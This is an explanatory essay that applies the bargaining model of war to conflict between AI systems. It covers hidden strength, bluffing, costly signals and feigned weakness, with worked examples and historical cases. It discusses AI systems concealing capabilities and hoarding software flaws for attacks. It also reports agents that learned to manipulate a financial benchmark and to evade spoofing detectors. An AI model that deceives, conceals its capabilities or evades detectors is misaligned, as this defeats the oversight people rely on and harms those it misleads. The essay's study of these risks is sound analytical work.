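# Hidden strength and bluffing as a cause of war between AI systems

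## Why war between rational rivals needs an explanation

The bargaining model of war, a theory from political science, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as land, money or control of a resource, and can either divide it by agreement or fight over it. Because fighting destroys part of it, both sides should do better with an agreement that gives each about the share it could expect to win. Wars still happen, and the theory is meant to explain what stops the two sides from reaching or keeping such an agreement.

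The political scientist James Fearon gave the theory its most influential form in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He wrote about states, but researchers have since applied his model to AI rivals, meaning two or more AI systems with conflicting goals, their own resources and the means to harm each other. Here, "war" means any contest that settles a dispute by force and uses up or destroys resources, including a campaign of cyberattacks or sabotage.

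### The bargaining range

Wars are destructive, yet they recur. One common explanation is that leaders are irrational and neglect the losses war causes. Another is that leaders keep the benefits of war for themselves while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon thought both explanations important in practice, but he set them aside and asked how war could start between two sides that each reason well, act as a single body and suffer losses from the fighting.

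Suppose A and B want a prize worth 1 and can divide it in any proportion. Call A's share x, so that B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs A cA and costs B cB, both greater than zero and in units of the prize. A's expected payoff from war is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which is p − cA. B's is 1 − p − cB.

A prefers a settlement to war whenever x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, whenever x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any split between p − cA and p + cB to fighting, and this interval is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, which the two sides can share if they don't fight. A change in p moves the range up or down. So a lopsided balance of strength gives the weaker side a worse deal, but it does not by itself give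 either side a reason to fight.

In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead start a war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less than $30. Any whole-dollar split that gives each player at least $31 leaves both better off than war.

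Costs in the model are relative to what a side stands to gain, so the less a side cares about the prize, the higher its cost of war for the same amount of damage. Where the range lies therefore depends on both strength, which is whatever raises a side's chance of winning, and resolve, which is how willing a side is to bear the costs of war for what is at stake.

Fearon needed three assumptions for the result and thought none of them especially strong.

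There is a single true probability that A would win, but the two sides may not know it. If each were certain of its own victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both sides $80. But a rational side knows that two such estimates cannot both be right, and it can work out that some split is better for both sides than war, even if it cannot tell which one.

Neither side likes gambling with the prize. Each likes a sure half at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If both sides dislike risk, a bargaining range exists even when war costs nothing. If they like risk, the range can disappear. Suppose a share x is worth x² to the side that holds it, and keep the cost of war at 0.2. War at even odds is still worth 0.3 to each side, but each now needs a share of about 0.55 to match it, and the two shares add up to more than the whole prize. Fearon compared a leader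 with such preferences to a compulsive gambler. He suggested Hitler as a possible example but doubted that there had been many.

The prize can be divided. If the only possible settlements gave one player $100 and the other nothing, the player who would get nothing would do better to fight for an expected $30.

### What counts as an explanation

Much writing on the causes of war stops at the finding that each side expected to gain. In the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's formal theory of 1981, war can be rational if both sides expect more from fighting than from the status quo. The $100 example shows why this is not enough to explain war. Each player expects to end the war $30 better off than with nothing, and so "expects to gain", but both would do better under any of 39 whole-dollar splits. An explanation has to compare war with the settlements the two sides could have reached.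 Even the winner of a war would have done better to get the same result without the losses from fighting.

Fearon applied this test to other familiar explanations. The lack of a world government to stop states from using force explains why war is possible, but not why two states would choose it despite the losses. Fear of a rising rival is also not enough on its own. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer its neighbour concessions, and a full explanation must show why it cannot do so.

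Two explanations pass the test. One is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Private information here means facts relevant to a war that only one side knows. It would not explain war by itself, because the two sides could tell each other what they know. But each side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or resolve, or sometimes by hiding it, and each knows the other can too.

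The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides want a deal, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and nobody can hold it to its word. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that, in the $100 example, whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.8. A surprise attack is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = $60 to either player, so each needs at least $60 to leave the other alone, but there is only $100 to divide. In general, if A wins with probability pf when it strikes first and ps when B does, no peaceful split can hold once pf − ps is greater than cA + cB. Neither side is hiding anything here. Both would still prefer some agreements to an open fight, but neither can trust the other to keep one.

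A rising rival creates the same kind of problem over time. It may sincerely offer generous terms today, but it cannot bind itself to honour them once it is stronger. The declining side may then attack early, less because it fears a later attack than because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

Fearon was much more doubtful about indivisible prizes. The logic is sound, as the all-or-nothing version of the $100 example shows, but real disputes usually have many parts. The sides can also add payments or concessions on other matters, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Where an object cannot be split, the sides can take turns with it or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian war grew out of a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Two kings could in principle have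 alternated, and Fearon argues that convention and domestic politics ruled this out, not the nature of a throne. The *Conflict* section of the AI Safety Book, a textbook on AI risk, nonetheless lists indivisible issues among the reasons AI agents might fight, along with shifts in power and misrepresentation.

### When the model fits AI systems

The algebra doesn't refer to states, and several writers have applied it to AI systems. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni 2022) considers war between AGIs, meaning artificial general intelligences with broadly human abilities or better. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies the model to a war between AI systems and humans, and argues that private information and commitment problems are both unusually likely there, partly because AI strength is so hard to judge. *Coordination challenges for preventing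 AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares the danger of conflict between AI systems to a Cold War standoff and counts human extinction among the worst outcomes.

The model applies only if each system's goals stay steady enough throughout the dispute for "it would rather have $40 than $30" to be a useful prediction. The systems do not need feelings or humanlike minds. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), which uses bargaining theory to study humans and AI, requires only that each party act as if it pursues goals and that those goals can differ. The systems need not have escaped human control, either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) points out that AI agents that faithfully serve different users will compete to some degree because their users do.

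The systems must also hold resources worth dividing and be able to harm each other. Goldstein argues that AI systems can wage war without a government, because they need only enough collective decision-making to gather power and use it. A single very capable system, a swarm of identical copies or a union of different systems could all manage this. What matters for Fearon's argument is that the same party fights, bargains and suffers the losses from war.

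That cost has to matter to the systems themselves. Clifton and colleagues described two kinds of agent for which it might not. A purely spiteful agent wants whatever is worst for its rival, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement except its favourite. There may be no bargaining range between such an agent and its rival, in which case war between them needs no further explanation. Clifton and colleagues thought such extreme agents were unlikely.

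Finally, the model is most useful when the rivals have roughly comparable power. Goldstein compares an overwhelming mismatch to humans stepping on ant-hills, where nobody needs a theory of bargaining to see what will happen. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.99 and would lose the equivalent of 1 per cent of the prize by fighting. A will then accept nothing below 98 per cent of the prize. A bargaining range still exists, but B can hope for 2 per cent at most, and a small error by A about B's strength hardly matters. Mohseni gave a reason to expect AI to push rivals towards such a mismatch. On this account, the harm a weaker party can do matters in proportion to what the stronger one can produce, so a fixed amount of damage matters less as the stronger party grows.

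Within those limits, Clifton and colleagues kept private information and the inability to commit from Fearon's list of causes, and added miscoordination and conflict-prone preferences.

Miscoordination can cause war even when neither side has secrets about its strength or resolve and both can commit to anything. Suppose each player in the $100 example irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets $60, before learning what the other has done. Either demand alone would have been acceptable, since it would leave the other player $40, more than the $30 from war. But the two demands total $120, so the players fight. Their ability to commit leads to war here, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that more capable AI systems will avoid war by making binding promises.

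Conflict-prone preferences are milder forms of spite and unforgivingness, along with a taste for risk. They make the other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of deals both players would accept. If each player dislikes the other having a dollar as much as losing 50 cents of its own, a range of $30 to $70 shrinks to about $43 to $57. If each dislikes it as much as losing a full dollar, both will accept only an even split.

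Clifton and colleagues believed this list complete, apart from a few far-fetched cases, and gave an informal argument for it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no side can do better by changing only its own. Suppose that the sides have no secrets, can make promises of the form "I will settle if you do", and can draw lots. A 2010 theorem of Kalai and colleagues then implies that any settlement that wastes nothing and gives each side more than it could secure alone is an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium involves war, some side has a secret or cannot commit, or the prize is indivisible and the sides cannot draw lots for it. These are Fearon's three candidate explanations. Drawing lots also requires commitment, because the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it to do so. In the remaining cases a peaceful equilibrium exists and the sides miss it, usually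 because they guess wrongly about each other's strategies.

In this argument, a rational agent is one that maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, and it need not be intelligent in any other way. Hammond and colleagues concluded that general advances in AI may not by default fix bargaining failures caused by private information, because these failures come from what each side stands to gain by pressing for more under uncertainty.

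## How hidden strength and the incentive to mislead lead to war

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are in dispute over some computing capacity. A names the share it wants, and B either accepts the rest or fights. The capacity is worth 1, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.8 and a strong B with probability 0.4. Only B knows its type, meaning whether it is weak or strong.

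| | Weak B | Strong B |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning a war | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| What war is worth to A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| What war is worth to B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bargaining range (A's share) | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

If A knew B's type, there would be no war. A would demand 0.9 from a weak B or 0.5 from a strong one, and B would accept because it could do no better by fighting. (The example assumes that B settles when war and a settlement are worth the same to it. A could make sure of this by asking for very slightly less.)

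### A larger demand and a higher risk of war

A does not know whether B is weak or strong, and only two demands are worth considering, 0.5 and 0.9. Both types accept 0.5, so asking for less gives up part of the prize without making war less likely. A strong B fights over any demand above 0.5, but a weak B accepts up to 0.9, so if A asks for more than 0.5, it should ask for 0.9. Above 0.9, both types fight.

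Raising its demand from 0.5 to 0.9 gains A 0.4 if B is weak. If B is strong, A has to fight and gets 0.3 instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.2. If A thinks B is weak with probability q, the larger demand is better for A when 0.4q is greater than 0.2(1 − q), or when q is above 1/3.

If A thinks the two types of B are equally likely, demanding 0.9 gives it an expected 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 from the safe demand. So A demands 0.9, and half the time B is strong and they go to war. That war gives A an expected 0.3 and B an expected 0.5, although both would have preferred any split that gave A between 0.3 and 0.5. This happens even though A knew the odds and made the choice that was best for it on average.

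The gain of 0.4 is the difference between A's chances against the two types, and the loss of 0.2 is the total damage from the war. A therefore gambles more readily when the types are further apart or when war does less damage. If war did only 0.01 of damage to each side, A would gamble once q passed 1/21, just under 5 per cent. At q = 0.05, war would come 95 per cent of the time. This is worrying if AI rivals can fight by cyberattack with little damage to either side.

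Fearon proved a more general result for when the two sides agree about strength and only B's cost of war is secret. Under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war as long as A's own cost is small enough. Suppose both sides know that a war would be an even fight, that it would cost A 0.1, and that B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. A's best demand is then 0.65. B fights if war would cost it less than 0.15, so the risk of war is 37.5 per cent. A would demand just 0.5, which B would accept whatever its cost, only if A's own cost were 0.4 or more.

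The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In this second example, the two sides agree exactly and still fight. A needs to know the worst deal B would accept, which depends on B's costs as much as on its strength.

### Why A does not come back with a better offer

Only a strong B turns down a demand of 0.9, so A can infer from a refusal that B is strong. A then knows that both sides would be better off with a split that gave A, say, 0.4, which raises the question of why A doesn't offer one instead of fighting.

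If B expected a refusal to bring a better offer, it would refuse even when weak, and A would learn nothing about B's strength from the refusal. A refusal can distinguish a strong B from a weak one only if it carries a real risk of war.

A could try a milder version, promising that after a refusal it would fight only with probability r and would otherwise settle for 0.5. A weak B that refused could then expect 0.1r + 0.5(1 − r), so the largest demand it would accept is 0.5 + 0.4r. Against a strong B, A would average 0.5 − 0.2r. If the types are equally likely, A's overall expectation is 0.5 + 0.1r, which is highest when r is 1. A therefore does best by always fighting after a refusal, as in the original final demand.

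Fey and Kenkel (2019) showed in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* that this holds beyond the example, for negotiations with any order of offers, counteroffers and messages. If two types of a country both end up settling, they must get the same terms, because otherwise the one with the worse deal would copy the other's behaviour. Types too strong to accept those terms fight. A single final demand produces the same pattern, so every equilibrium of a more complicated negotiation has a matching final demand with the same risk of war and the same division of the prize. The result covers hidden strength as well as hidden costs. It excludes negotiations whose rules include chance events, and it assumes that what the sides do while bargaining does not change how a war would go.

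They also checked the historical record and found that crises in which a state issued an ultimatum were no more likely to end in war than others. This fits their theory, though the lack of a difference could have many other causes.

In some models, hidden information can lead to a delayed peaceful agreement, not just to immediate agreement or war. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, pointed out that real disputes often end peacefully after several rounds of offers, and that it is unclear why a state would ever abandon bargaining for a wasteful war. In their model, the dissatisfied side can reach a peaceful agreement after some delay if it is not too impatient. So patient bargaining may sometimes take the place of war in the example, although delay also brings losses.

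### Why B cannot simply say how strong it is

B could avoid the war by telling A that it is strong, if A believed it. But a weak B has a reason to say the same thing. If it admits it is weak, A demands 0.9 and B keeps 0.1. If it says it is strong and A believes it, A demands 0.5 and B keeps 0.5. A weak B gains 0.4 by lying and loses nothing, so both types claim to be strong and A learns nothing from the claim. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check.

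Fearon proved the point formally for the case where B's war costs are hidden. In his model, B can announce anything before A makes its demand. If A's demand depended on what B announced, every type of B would choose the announcement that brought the smallest demand. So in equilibrium A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. The proof assumes that A does not choose its demand at random. Fearon suspected the result held without this assumption but could not prove it.

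Fearon's main example is the crisis of July 1914. Germany had secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and its leaders needed to know whether Russia would fight. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not accept military action against Serbia. The warning changed little in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, the German chancellor pretended to support a British proposal for a conference so that Austria and Germany would not look like the aggressors. Fearon thought this pretence may be why the British foreign secretary gave no stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

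B's statements can still be informative, however. If B expects many similar disputes, it may tell the truth in this one to protect its reputation. Statements can also be informative when there is more than one thing to bargain over. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, found that with two issues at stake, statements alone can have large effects on what the other side believes and does. For example, if B says that it would fight over computing capacity but not over electricity, it invites A to press for the electricity, so B would not want to say this if it cared more about electricity.

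In the running example, B can also make its claim without penalty because A can respond only by changing its demand. Real rivals can do more. In Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), a state that comes to see another as hostile can find new allies, build up its arms or strike first. These possible reactions mean that statements alone can change beliefs. If B claims to be dangerous, A may start preparing for war, which would be a poor result for a weak B that only wanted a better deal.

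### Signals that cost something

If words are not enough, a strong B can send a costly signal by doing something that is worthwhile for a strong B but would not be for a weak one.

When A makes a final demand, a strong B gets 0.5 whether or not A knows its type, so it has no reason to give up anything to prove its strength. Suppose instead that once A is convinced of B's type, the two split the savings from avoiding war equally. The savings are 0.2, so each side gets 0.1 more than it would from war. A weak B then gets 0.2 and a strong B gets 0.6.

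A weak B that passes for strong gets 0.6 instead of 0.2, a gain of 0.4. A strong B gains only 0.1 from being believed, because if it fails to convince A, it can still fight, which is worth 0.5. Suppose B can send a signal that requires both types to give up the same amount, such as destroying some of its own resources. A strong B will give up at most 0.1 to be believed, while a weak B will give up as much as 0.4, so a weak B would also be willing to send any signal that a strong B would send.

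This kind of signal fails with other numbers too. If the types were so close in strength that a strong B would rather accept a weak B's terms than fight, both types would gain the same amount from passing for strong, so a loss that deterred one from sending the signal would also deter the other. A useful signal must reduce a weak B's payoff by much more than a strong B's. With the original numbers, the reduction must be at most 0.1 for a strong B and at least 0.4 for a weak B.

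A strong B can show its strength by accepting a risk of war, because a weak B has more to lose from war. If A and B agree on the strong B's terms, B gets 0.6. If they fight, a strong B gets 0.5 and a weak B gets 0.1, so a strong B loses only 0.1 by fighting, while a weak B loses 0.5. Suppose B can convince A only by taking a step that leads to war with probability r. A weak B will not copy this step if 0.6(1 − r) + 0.1r is no more than the 0.2 it gets otherwise, which requires r to be at least 0.8. A strong B will still take the step when r is 0.8, since it expects 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52, slightly more than the 0.5 it would get by fighting.

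So the signal works, but it leads to war four times out of five. Fearon warned that costly signals do not in general remove the risk of war and may even increase it, and the example shows how. Suppose A thinks that B is weak with probability 1/4. Without a signal, A would demand 0.5 and there would be peace. If B can signal first, a strong B will do so, because it expects 0.52 from signalling and would get a certain 0.5 otherwise. The chance of war then rises from zero to 60 per cent.

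According to Fearon, states signal by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would embarrass their leaders if they backed down. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) sorts such signals into two groups. Some sink costs, meaning that the sender spends money at once, whatever happens later, as when it mobilises troops. Others tie the sender's hands, meaning that it suffers only if it fails to carry out its threat.

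In the example, sunk costs fail because they are the same for both types. Tying hands is more promising, because a weak B that has bound itself must either fight a war it will probably lose or accept the penalty for backing down. But the usual penalty comes from voters who punish a leader for bluffing. Fearon noted that a government with perfectly secure leaders and no such public would have to stake its reputation abroad, spend money on mobilisation or run the risks of limited fighting. An AI system that answers to nobody seems to be in the same position.

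Some actions both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war. In models with only sunk costs or only tied hands, nobody bluffs in equilibrium. Bluffing is possible in Slantchev's model, so a rival's preparations for war are weaker evidence of its resolve than the simpler models suggest. However, a strong side in his model doesn't have to accept a higher risk of war to get better terms, because its preparations make war look worse to its opponent.

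### War fought to show strength

As a last resort, a state can show its strength by fighting. Fearon suggested that a rising state may look for a war to show that it is stronger than others think, and that a declining one may fight to show that it is still strong. A small state or group may fight a hopeless war so that others learn how hard it is to subdue. Fearon's examples are Finland against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia. Some writers similarly explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as wars to protect a reputation for being willing to fight.

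Suppose that B fights A while a third AI system, C, watches, and that C initially thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong B wins with probability 0.6 and a weak B with probability 0.2. If B wins, C should raise its probability that B is strong from 1/2 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 3/4. If B loses, C should lower it to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 1/3. If C then makes its own demand of B, with the same odds and costs as A faced, it will make the safe demand of 0.5 if B won and the risky demand of 0.9 if B lost.

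One war is quite poor evidence of strength, because a quarter of the time a B that has just won is weak and got lucky. Losing doesn't prove that B is weak either. C would have demanded 0.9 even without the war, so a strong B that loses has suffered the damage of a war and still faces the same demand. Fighting to demonstrate strength also works only if the war leaves B about as strong as before.

### Hiding strength

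So far, every type of B has wanted A to think it is strong, but a strong B sometimes has reason to hide its strength. According to Fearon, a state that reveals its strength may make itself easier to attack or hurt its chance of a successful first strike, and a state that reveals its willingness to fight may look like the aggressor.

Suppose B is strong because it has a way into A's systems that A has not found. If B proves its strength by revealing this, A can block the way in, raising A's chance of winning from 0.4 to, say, 0.6. If they then divide the prize according to the new odds and split the savings from avoiding war equally, B gets 0.4. B could have expected 0.5 by attacking without revealing its secret. B should reveal the secret only if doing so raises A's chance of winning by less than 0.1, because a strong B gains only 0.1 from being believed.

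The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is Fearon's main case of two sides that disagreed about strength. The two disputed Korea and Manchuria, and during 1903 Japan repeatedly offered to compromise. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war, which they saw as an expensive distraction in the wrong part of the world. But they, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia would win one, so they believed Japan would have to settle for less.

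At the imperial council that decided on war on 4 February 1904, the Japanese army's chief of staff put the chance of winning at about even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had a far better intelligence service than Russia and knew where the Russian forces in north-east Asia were weak. It also knew how much a decade of reform, training and investment had improved its own army, which had seen little fighting. Among the European powers, only Britain, which had recently allied with Japan, understood this well.

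Fearon argued that Japan might well have convinced Russia of what it knew if it could have, since almost all historians who have studied the case agree that the Japanese government was ready to compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement that Japan's army was better than it looked. Explaining how it planned to win might have made Japan more convincing, but would have helped Russia prepare for the attack. So Russia kept making demands suited to a weak opponent, much as A does when it is nearly sure that B is weak.

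How well the case fits the theory depends on why Russia thought so little of the Japanese army. The historian Ian Nish wrote that many Russians took a "derisory" view of it, and suggested that a deliberate Japanese policy of secrecy may have caused this. If so, Russia lacked information. If the cause was prejudice, a more rational Russia might have seen the danger without learning any Japanese secret.

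Fearon himself doubted that secret strength explains many wars. If it did, a rival's refusal to back down should make leaders less confident of winning, just as A learns that B is strong when B refuses 0.9. He knew of no clear case of this in an international crisis, although leaders often change their minds about a rival's willingness to fight. He thought disagreements about strength might come less from secrets than from the difficulty of judging something as complicated as a war.

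He also admitted that nobody had yet worked out the theory of why states hide their strength. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) took up that problem, starting from a puzzle about the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces had beaten the North Korean army and had to decide whether to occupy the North. China wanted to prevent an occupation, but the Americans found few signs that it would fight. As far as anyone could see, China had not mobilised its economy, prepared Beijing for air raids or moved large numbers of troops into Korea. It had issued warnings, but some of them went through a diplomat whom the Americans distrusted.

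By the logic of costly signals, this looked like weakness. In late November the American command had more than 440,000 troops and estimated that it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", and it launched an offensive meant to bring the soldiers "home by Christmas". China had in fact moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea. They hid by day, and their officers were authorized to shoot any man who moved when aircraft were overhead. Their counterattack defeated the offensive. But if China wanted to keep the Americans out of the North, it is hard to see why it hid its strongest deterrent.

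Slantchev argues that a strong side has two conflicting aims. During bargaining it wants its opponent to think it is strong, but if war comes it wants its opponent to think it is weak and be unprepared. In his model, the side whose strength is hidden makes a final demand. If the other side refuses, that side can pay to prepare before the war starts, which is worth the money only against a strong opponent.

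Suppose B now makes the demand in the running example. Preparing costs A 0.2, and it cuts a strong B's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3 and a weak B's from 0.2 to 0.1. A will then prepare only if it thinks B is more likely to be strong than weak. Suppose also that A initially thinks B is strong with probability 0.6.

In the equilibrium of Slantchev's model, a weak B demands 0.5 and A accepts. A strong B demands 0.5 two-thirds of the time and 0.6 otherwise. The larger demand convinces A that B is strong, and A accepts it three times out of four and otherwise prepares and fights. A strong B therefore expects 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5 from the larger demand, the same as it gets by demanding 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer either. When A hears a demand of 0.5, it should think that B is as likely to be strong as weak, so the absence of a signal is not clear evidence of weakness.

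Feigned weakness makes war less likely in this example, where war comes only 5 per cent of the time. If a strong B always revealed itself, A would know that a B making the smaller demand was weak and would accept a demand of no more than 0.3. To stop weak Bs from asking for 0.6 instead, A would have to refuse that demand at least half the time, and the risk of war would be at least 30 per cent. Slantchev used this argument to question the idea that democracies bargain better because they find it hard to hide their intentions. A side that cannot hide gets worse terms when it is weak and runs a greater risk of war when it is strong.

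The danger is greater when the terms available to a weak side are so poor that a strong side would rather fight, even against a prepared opponent. It will then ask for those terms only if there is some chance that its opponent will refuse and enter the war unprepared. Slantchev found that a strong side is more likely to lure its opponent into war in this way when the losses from war are small, and also when preparing takes the opponent little effort. In a second version of the model, in which both sides choose how hard to fight, a strong side still does better when its opponent thinks it weak, because the opponent then makes less effort. But in that version a side that feigns weakness always gets a peaceful settlement. Slantchev suspected that this result came from the formula he used for the odds of winning.

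Korea fits the more dangerous version better, though Slantchev was careful not to overstate how much the model explains. The model leaves out politics inside both countries, and war may already have been unavoidable by November. Some historians think China's threats were credible and the Americans wrongly dismissed them, while others think China wanted to fight. If it did, hiding its army needs no special explanation.

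Feigning weakness also makes it harder for the strong side to learn from its opponent's actions. Normally, an opponent's willingness to take large risks is some evidence that it is strong. But a side that has worked to make its opponent overconfident cannot draw that conclusion, because the boldness may come from the false belief it planted. Beijing could learn little about American strength from the "home by Christmas" offensive, since the Americans had launched it without knowing that most of the Chinese army was there.

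## What is hidden about an AI system's strength

In the running example, B is either weak or strong, and only B knows which. The strength of a real AI system would come from many sources, and a rival could see some of them much better than others. A rival also wants to know how B's strength compares with its own, which B may not know.

### What a rival can see

A war between AI rivals would depend partly on physical resources. An outsider can estimate how much computing power a rival owns because a large data centre needs a building, a grid connection and cooling equipment, and its chips come from a few manufacturers. The estimate is less accurate if the rival also rents or steals capacity elsewhere.

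The rest is mostly software. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its algorithms are the methods its developers used to train and run it. Both are stored as files, and a data centre looks the same from outside whichever files it holds.

The number of running copies is also hard to see. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that developers can easily duplicate AI software. Suppose an outsider counts 100,000 chips in a rival's buildings and thinks one copy of last year's model needs ten of them. The outsider would estimate that the rival can run at most 10,000 copies. But if the rival has privately found a way to run the same model on two chips, it can run 50,000. The outsider also cannot tell how many copies are busy with ordinary work and how many are free to fight.

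| Source of strength | What an outsider can see | What the owner loses by showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and buildings | Most of it | Little, though a rival learns what to attack |
| Algorithms | Almost nothing until the owner publishes them | Its lead, because rivals can copy them |
| Weights | How the model behaves, if the public can use it | Its lead, and rivals can search the model for weaknesses |
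| Number of running copies | An upper limit set by the chips | Little, but the number can change within hours |
| Access to other systems | Nothing, unless the victims notice | The access, once the victims shut it out |
| Unused software flaws | Nothing | The flaws, once someone fixes them |

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats such cases as information asymmetries, in which agents have different information relevant to their interaction. In the standard example, the seller of a used car knows its condition but the buyer cannot trust the seller's description, so a good car may go unsold even though both would gain from the sale.

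The report gives two reasons why one agent may not know what another knows. Agents with the same goal may lack the time or the means to tell each other everything, and agents with different goals may prefer to keep what they know to themselves. The report predicts that the second reason will matter more as AI systems become more capable. That seems right for AI rivals, which could probably exchange a full description of their forces in seconds if they both wanted to.

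AI agents have also learned to mislead without being instructed to. The report describes an experiment in which Shearer and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to maximise its trading profit, and the agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. It also describes a study of spoofing, a tactic for misleading other traders. Wang and Wellman (2020) found that a spoofer could adapt to evade improving detectors, but that the disguise made its spoofing less effective. Hiding strength could have a similar drawback, because a system that keeps most of its copies idle to look weak loses the work they would have done.

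### Secrets that lose their value when shown

B can reveal a better training method and still use it, although A may catch up. If B reveals a flaw in A's software, as in the previous section's example, A fixes the flaw and B can no longer exploit it.

A flaw can also lose its value even if the AI system that found it keeps it secret. Suppose a system finds two flaws in a programming language that many websites use and saves them for a war. If security researchers later find the same flaws and the language's developers release a fix, the system can no longer use them against servers whose owners install the fix, even if its rival never suspected anything.

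So B may not know how strong it is, even when its strength comes from something only it knows. Suppose a strong B owes its advantage to one flaw. B wins a war with probability 0.6 if the flaw still works and 0.2 if it has been fixed. Each month there is a one in ten chance that somebody finds and fixes the flaw, and B cannot check whether it still works without revealing it. After six months the flaw still works with probability 0.53, and B's chance of winning is about 0.41. War is then worth 0.31 to B, down from 0.5 at the start.

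This gives B a reason to fight early or to collect more flaws. If B has ten such flaws and needs only one, the chance that at least one still works after six months is above 99.9 per cent. A does not know how many flaws B has collected, so it cannot tell whether B's advantage is about to disappear or will last.

### Goldstein's seven reasons

Goldstein argues that the outcome of a war between AI systems and humans would be unusually hard to predict, and gives seven reasons. Two of them are weaker when both sides are AIs.

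In a war between humans and AIs, each side's strength would be hard to judge partly because the two are physically so different. Biological and chemical weapons may do nothing to an AI, and it is hard to say how well other human methods of attack would work. But AI rivals would run on similar chips and may have learned from much the same text, so each could look for the other's weak points by studying its own. AI systems may also make decisions within nanoseconds, and nobody knows how much this would help them against humans. Two AI rivals would both be fast, so there would be a gap in speed only if one had better hardware or, say, had to wait for a person to approve its actions.

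The type of fighting makes strength at least as hard to judge between AIs as between AIs and humans. Goldstein expects an AI–human war to be largely digital, fought over information or large parts of the internet, and there is little record of such wars. Human armies mostly use weapons that others have used before, and each side often knows roughly what the other has spent on them. If an AI doesn't need land or soldiers, its opponent has even less evidence of its strength.

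Goldstein also notes that no AI–human war has ever happened, while human enemies have often fought each other before, sometimes over the same territory. AI rivals have no past wars to learn from either. They might build up a record faster than states do, because small cyberattacks take few resources and happen often, but small attacks may be a poor guide to a large one.

The remaining three reasons concern how little anyone understands AI systems. Their abilities are hard to measure, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of winning a war from a multiple-choice test score. AI systems develop their strategies in training, without anyone writing them down, so people have little insight into how the systems will pursue their goals. AI systems also often behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they were trained on.

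When both rivals are AI systems, these problems apply to both. A war would be unlike anything in either system's training, and each side's moves would put the other in unfamiliar situations.

Even when a war is hard to predict, it may be equally hard for both sides, so they may agree on the odds and keep the peace. Goldstein replies that humans and AIs may disagree because they may analyse the same data in different ways. The next section considers whether two AIs would also do so. He adds that humans may be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be a real opponent. AI rivals have no obvious reason to make that mistake about each other.

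Goldstein's last reply is that bluffing may have a larger effect when everyone is very unsure about AI abilities. In the running example, A ignores B's claims about its strength however unsure A is, so more uncertainty doesn't make a verbal bluff work any better. But it does mean A has to allow for a wider range of opponents, and A gambles more readily when the possible types of B are further apart.

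### What neither side knows

Most of Goldstein's reasons explain why both sides would be ignorant of an AI system's strength, not why one side would know something the other doesn't. A side has something to lie about only if it has such private information.

Suppose that neither A nor B knows whether B is weak or strong, and both think the two equally likely. Both therefore expect A to win a war with probability 0.6, which makes war worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A demands 0.7 and B accepts, so there is no war. When B knew its own type, with the same odds of being weak or strong, the two went to war half the time. A's expected payoff was 0.6, and B's, averaged over the two types, was 0.3. So A does better when neither system knows B's strength, and B does no worse on average.

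This peace lasts only if B cannot secretly find out how strong it is. Suppose B tests itself and A, unaware of this, still demands 0.7. If B learns that it is strong, it fights and expects 0.5, and if it learns that it is weak, it accepts 0.3. The average is 0.4, so B gains 0.1 by testing. If testing is free, A should expect B to do it, so A goes back to demanding 0.9, and half the time there is war.

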